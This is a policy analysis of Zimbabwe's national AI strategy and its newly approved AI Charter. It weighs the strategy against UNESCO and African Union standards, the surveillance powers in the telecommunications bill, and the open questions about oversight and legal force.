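Wanyama supports this by saying that Zimbabwe scored 0 in the "2024 Global Index on Responsible AI Governance". The first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, published in 2024, rated 138 countries and jurisdictions on human rights, responsible AI governance and national capacity. Wanyama's wording matches the name of the second dimension, so the zero is probably Zimbabwe's score for that dimension rather than its overall result, but Wanyama does not specify.

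Either way, the score reveals little about the strategy, because the index's researchers collected evidence from November 2021 to November 2023, ending roughly two years before Cabinet approved the strategy. A zero would mean that they found no government measures from that period that counted towards the score. The score is fair evidence that Zimbabwe started from a very low base, which is how Wanyama uses it. A later edition would be a better test of what the government has done since.

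### What UNESCO and the African Union ask for

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence sets a clearer standard for the systems in the June analysis. It asks governments to show that an AI method is appropriate and proportionate to a legitimate aim and does not violate human rights. It rules out both mass surveillance and social scoring, which means rating people on their general conduct and treating them better or worse as a result.

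The Recommendation does not define mass surveillance, and governments can exploit this. If the Fusion Centre examined the traffic records of every mobile phone user to find a few hundred suspects, officials could call the system targeted because analysts would investigate only the people it flagged. Critics would have the stronger argument that this is mass surveillance, because the software would have to examine everyone's records first, and the whole population would lose some privacy whether or not an analyst opened a file. A centre that monitored only government computers would clearly not be conducting mass surveillance.

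Wanyama says the strategy "falls short" of UNESCO's Recommendation on ethics and privacy, and calls for clearer rules on algorithmic bias, data security and institutional accountability. Public accounts of the strategy mention bias tests and complaint channels, so this criticism is fairest as a judgement about detail and enforcement. The gap is wider on surveillance, since none of the published accounts quotes a ban on mass surveillance or a promise to follow UNESCO's ban.

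The African Union's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, is mainly a programme for development. Wanyama finds that Zimbabwe's plan fits it well on farming, mining, health, education and control over data. The continental strategy also calls for legal safeguards, accountability and oversight institutions, where Zimbabwe still has most of its work to do. Both plans put growth first, so their close agreement does not show that Zimbabwe's plan protects privacy.

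Neither document is binding. The African Union's treaty on data protection and cybersecurity, the Malabo Convention, is binding, but only on countries that ratify it. According to MISA Zimbabwe, Zimbabwe has signed the convention but is among 39 African countries that have not ratified it. Ratification would turn some of the government's general commitments into obligations towards other states, though Zimbabweans would normally still need domestic legislation to rely on them in court.

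### A ban proposed in the state press

While officials were drafting the national strategy, Sagomba wrote in *AI strategy*, a column in the state-controlled Herald, that systems with unacceptable risks, "such as covert social scoring or mass surveillance, should be strictly prohibited". Sagomba proposed stricter rules, including impact assessments and human oversight, for high-risk uses such as biometric identification, and light rules for spam filters and translation tools. Sagomba also recommended public reports on high-risk systems and an independent ethics council with members from civil society and youth organisations.

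Sagomba, who does not oppose the government, uses the column to praise the minister's leadership and congratulate the people behind the drafting. They include Martin Muduva, who is listed with the initials of the Zimbabwe Human Rights Commission. If a commissioner did take part, the process included at least one official advocate for rights. But the column was one commentator's advice, and the published summaries do not show that the ministry accepted this part of it.

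The final strategy's risk-based approach broadly matches Sagomba's proposal and also follows the EU's AI Act. Copying the EU Act might not cover the systems that worry Sithole. The Act bans several practices, including some forms of social scoring and facial recognition, but it does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A Zimbabwean law with the same exclusion could leave the Fusion Centre exempt from AI regulation if ministers described its work as national security.

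The government does not appear to have replied publicly to the June analysis. Sagomba's column came too early to be a reply, and ministers' later speeches about responsible AI do not mention MISA Zimbabwe or its three objections. Ministries often leave criticism unanswered, and the lack of a reply does not mean the government accepts the objections. But simple factual questions, such as who would run the truth-checking platform, have had no official answer for more than five months.

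### Slow and poorly documented progress

It is hard to tell how far the flagship projects have got. The first phase of the strategy runs to the end of 2026. When it was more than half over, Magaya complained that the public had no way to compare results with the promised milestones. No public account appears to show Pangolin, the Fusion Centre or the Reality Check Platform in operation by early December, so Sithole's warning about all three still concerns planned systems.

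In November the finance ministry listed AI adoption among the priorities in its 2027 strategic plan, alongside fiscal discipline and better management of state-owned companies, according to The Zimbabwe Mail's *Treasury Targets AI, Accountability and SOE Reform for 2027* (2026). This suggests that money and administrative effort may follow, but a priority in a plan is a weaker commitment than a budget allocation, and the ministry may want AI for its own work, such as checking public accounts.

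The welfare minister, Edgar Moyo, told a United Nations summit in Baku that officials should judge AI by shorter waiting times, fewer repeat visits and prompt help for vulnerable households, not by the number of systems they install. Moyo cited a 2025 survey that put citizens' satisfaction with public services at 65.31% and identified delays, unequal access to digital platforms and barriers for disabled people. Sibanda reports that Moyo also warned that faster systems will have limited value if they exclude people without smartphones, formal documents or a reliable connection.

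These are sensible measures of service, and Moyo accepts a point Sithole made about access. But a welfare office could meet all of them while its staff looked up their neighbours' files, so an audit of who opened which records would have to accompany the figures on waiting times.

### The telecommunications bill and section 93L

The most concrete proposal for new surveillance powers is in the Postal and Telecommunications Amendment Bill, 2025. Jenfan Muswere, then the information minister, announced Cabinet's approval and said the bill would regulate communications through "an independent regulatory authority", attract investment, protect consumers and promote the ethical use of technology (Bulawayo24's *Zimbabwe cabinet approves Postal and Telecoms Bill*). MISA Zimbabwe accepts that parts of the bill are useful. A new tribunal would hear complaints, companies would have to share infrastructure,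 and a fund for underserved areas would also support people with disabilities.

The claim of independence is hard to reconcile with MISA Zimbabwe's reading of the bill. The minister would choose the regulator's whole board after consulting the President, with no independent selection process, and could direct the regulator's policy. Donations to the regulator would need the minister's approval. The bill would also send 10% of the fund for underserved areas to the ministry for "government infrastructure and policy initiatives". That description is broad enough to include AI systems, though MISA Zimbabwe does not claim that this is the purpose.

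POTRAZ is the Data Protection Authority, so the group is mistaken in warning that POTRAZ's wider mandate could overlap with the Authority's. The problem is that a single body would have even more duties to reconcile, under closer ministerial control.

Section 93L would let companies detain communications before any official approves. How dangerous this is depends a good deal on what counts as a communication. It is fairly ordinary for a courier to hold back a parcel that smells of cannabis. But to hold back a text message, a phone company must first know something about its content, sender or destination, so a power to detain messages would give the company a reason to monitor them.

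AI would make this easier. If an operator's security software wrongly flagged a union's strike call as phishing, an employee could treat the flag as grounds for suspicion and stop the messages. Even if the Prosecutor-General refused approval two days later, the strike meeting might already have passed. Operators would also have little reason to resist pressure from a government that controls their licences.

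The clause would also have to fit the 2007 law's ban on interception without a warrant or consent. Unless the bill specifies which rule prevails, an engineer who detained and read a message might be using a power under one Act while committing an offence under another. Legislators could avoid much of this trouble by limiting section 93L to physical post.

The telecommunications bill seems to have moved slowly. It is not among the six bills that The Zimbabwean's *BILL WATCH 6/2026* (2026) lists as due before the National Assembly in March, nor is it on the Senate's list in The Zimbabwean's *In Parliament This Week* for the week of 23 June. MISA Zimbabwe was still treating the bill as pending on 1 July, and there is no sign that Parliament has passed it since. Section 93L therefore has no legal effect, and MISA Zimbabwe still has time to seek changes.

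The Parliamentary Legal Committee must check ordinary bills against the Constitution. If it finds a conflict, it issues an adverse report, which members have to deal with before they can pass the bill. Three of the six bills in the March list, on state pensions, mining and the public service, were waiting for the Assembly to consider adverse reports. All three were still waiting in June, according to The Zimbabwean. A crowded timetable may partly explain these delays, but they suggest that an adverse report can at least delay a bill. Section 93L would give the committee an obvious reason to write one, because it does not require a judge's prior approval.

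### Cabinet approves the Charter

On 17 November 2026 Cabinet approved the National Artificial Intelligence Charter, which the finance minister, Mthuli Ncube, presented as chairman of the Cabinet Committee on National Development. The government says in the official briefing, quoted by Sibanda, that the Charter puts the strategy's pillars into operation "with binding ethical principles and commitments" to keep AI "human-centric, transparent, inclusive and aligned with national values and the Constitution". Telecompaper's *Zimbabwean cabinet approves charter to establish ethical rules for AI*, which summarises a report in The Herald, adds that the Charter sets up oversight mechanisms and a complaints process. The information minister, Soda Zhemu, also described the Charter's commitments as binding.

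Other accounts use milder language. *Zimbabwe's Cabinet Approves National AI Charter* (Whitehead, 2026) describes the Charter as a framework of ethical principles that will guide the strategy, while *Zimbabwe Cabinet Approves National Artificial Intelligence Charter* (The Zimbabwe Mail, 2026) emphasises governance oversight and accountability. The government does not appear to have published the Charter. All these descriptions seem to derive from the same Cabinet announcement, so their agreement does little to confirm what the Charter says.

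Sibanda says that government, business, academia, civil society and the wider public contributed, but names no organisations, so it is unclear whether MISA Zimbabwe was among them. There is no evidence that the June analysis prompted the Charter. The UN's resident coordinator had already asked for clear laws and independent oversight at the strategy's launch in March, and the government could already have been preparing a similar document, since its strategy has an ethics pillar.

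According to Sibanda, the Charter would safeguard Zimbabweans' rights and protect them against the use of AI for "fraud, exploitation and other harmful activities". These are things that criminals and dishonest companies do, whereas Sithole is mostly concerned about what the state might do. A charter could deal thoroughly with voice-cloning fraud without addressing police access to health records.

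### What "binding" could mean

Cabinet approval alone cannot make the Charter law, for the same reason it could not make the strategy law. Ministers can still make the Charter's commitments binding in several ways, which would affect ordinary citizens differently.

The strongest option would be an Act of Parliament, which could create the regulator, define forbidden uses, set penalties and give people a right to take complaints to court. But passing one would be slow, and a bad Act could put the gaps that Sithole criticises into law.

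Regulations under the Cyber and Data Protection Act would be quicker. The government issued its 2024 rules on licensing data controllers this way. Regulations cannot go beyond the purposes of the Act that authorises them, so they could cover AI systems that use personal records but probably not every use of AI. They also could not remove the Act's security exemptions, which only Parliament can change.

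The government might mean "binding" only in an everyday sense. It can instruct ministries to follow the Charter and discipline officials who disobey, and it can put the principles into contracts with technology suppliers. But officials would answer to their superiors, and suppliers to the contracting ministry. Someone whose welfare payment stopped after a computer error could not ordinarily sue for a breach of the instructions or the contract.

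She might have an indirect argument under the Administrative Justice Act, which requires public bodies to act lawfully, reasonably and fairly when their decisions affect people's rights or legitimate expectations. If the Charter promised a human review of automated decisions and an office refused her one, her lawyer could argue that the public promise had created such an expectation. The lawyer would need the Charter's exact words, which is a practical reason for the government to publish it.

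Until the government identifies a legal instrument, the safest interpretation of "binding" is that ministers have told their own departments to comply. Such an instruction can still help, because many failures of public computer systems come from carelessness, and officials often follow written instructions that no court would enforce. It offers much less protection when the order to misuse a system comes from the top of government.

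### How the Charter answers the June objections

The Charter addresses some of Sithole's complaints in name, and the official descriptions leave the important details open.

| Objection in June | What officials have announced | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles lack legal force | "Binding" commitments | Which law or instrument makes them binding |
| Oversight is not independent | Oversight mechanisms | Who appoints the overseers, and whether they can inspect the President's office |
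| People cannot challenge AI-based decisions | A complaints process | Who hears complaints, and whether they can order a remedy |
| "National interest" has no definition | Alignment with "national values and the Constitution" | Who decides what the values require |
| Intrusive monitoring lacks judicial control | Nothing | Whether a judge would have any role |
| Nobody has named an operator for the truth-checking platform | Nothing | The operator, its criteria and the effect of its labels |

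The complaints process is the most promising addition, because the June analysis criticised the lack of a way to contest AI-driven assessments. It would be most useful for visible decisions, such as a refused benefit or a wrong traffic fine. It could also help an editor whose story the Reality Check Platform had labelled false, provided that the platform's operators did not also hear the complaint. Like the strategy's own complaint channels, it would not help people under secret monitoring, so an inspector would need the power to open files without a complaint.

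The reference to the Constitution is also a modest improvement. "National values" on its own would be as open to interpretation as "national interest", but the Constitution lists founding values that include fundamental human rights, and its section 86 sets conditions for limiting rights. A complaints body that took the reference seriously could ask whether a system was necessary and proportionate. The Constitution already applied to these systems, so the Charter would add something only if it made officials answer those questions before they switched a system on.

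### An AI officer in every ministry

On 4 December Whitehead reported that every ministry and government agency must appoint an AI liaison officer and draw up an implementation plan. If each officer kept a list of the AI systems in their ministry or agency, including their purposes and the data they used, the government would have its first full inventory of its own AI. Campaigners could then request it under the freedom of information law.

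The officers' independence is a weak point, because someone whose job is to get AI adopted will be reluctant to report that a popular project breaks the rules. The data protection officers that organisations have had to appoint since 2024 have a clearer duty to check compliance, under regulations with legal force. A small ministry might give both jobs to the same person, who would then have to promote a system and also check its compliance. Moyo's call in Baku for clearly defined responsibilities and role-specific training applies here.

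Taken literally, "every ministry and agency" includes the defence ministry, the police, the Central Intelligence Organisation and, through the Office of the President, the Monitoring Centre. It is unclear from the published accounts of the Charter and the order whether security bodies are exempt, or whether they may keep their plans secret. An exemption would be much easier to defend for software that tracks hostile aircraft, for example, than for software that examines the communications of Zimbabweans who are not suspected of anything.

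A security agency could publish the legal power it relies on, the kinds of data it collects, how long it keeps them and how many warrants it obtained in a year without helping criminals or foreign spies. It could leave out names, targets and technical methods, and a judge or a parliamentary committee could inspect the rest in private. If the government publishes the ministries' plans, they will be an early indication of whether it intends anything like this.
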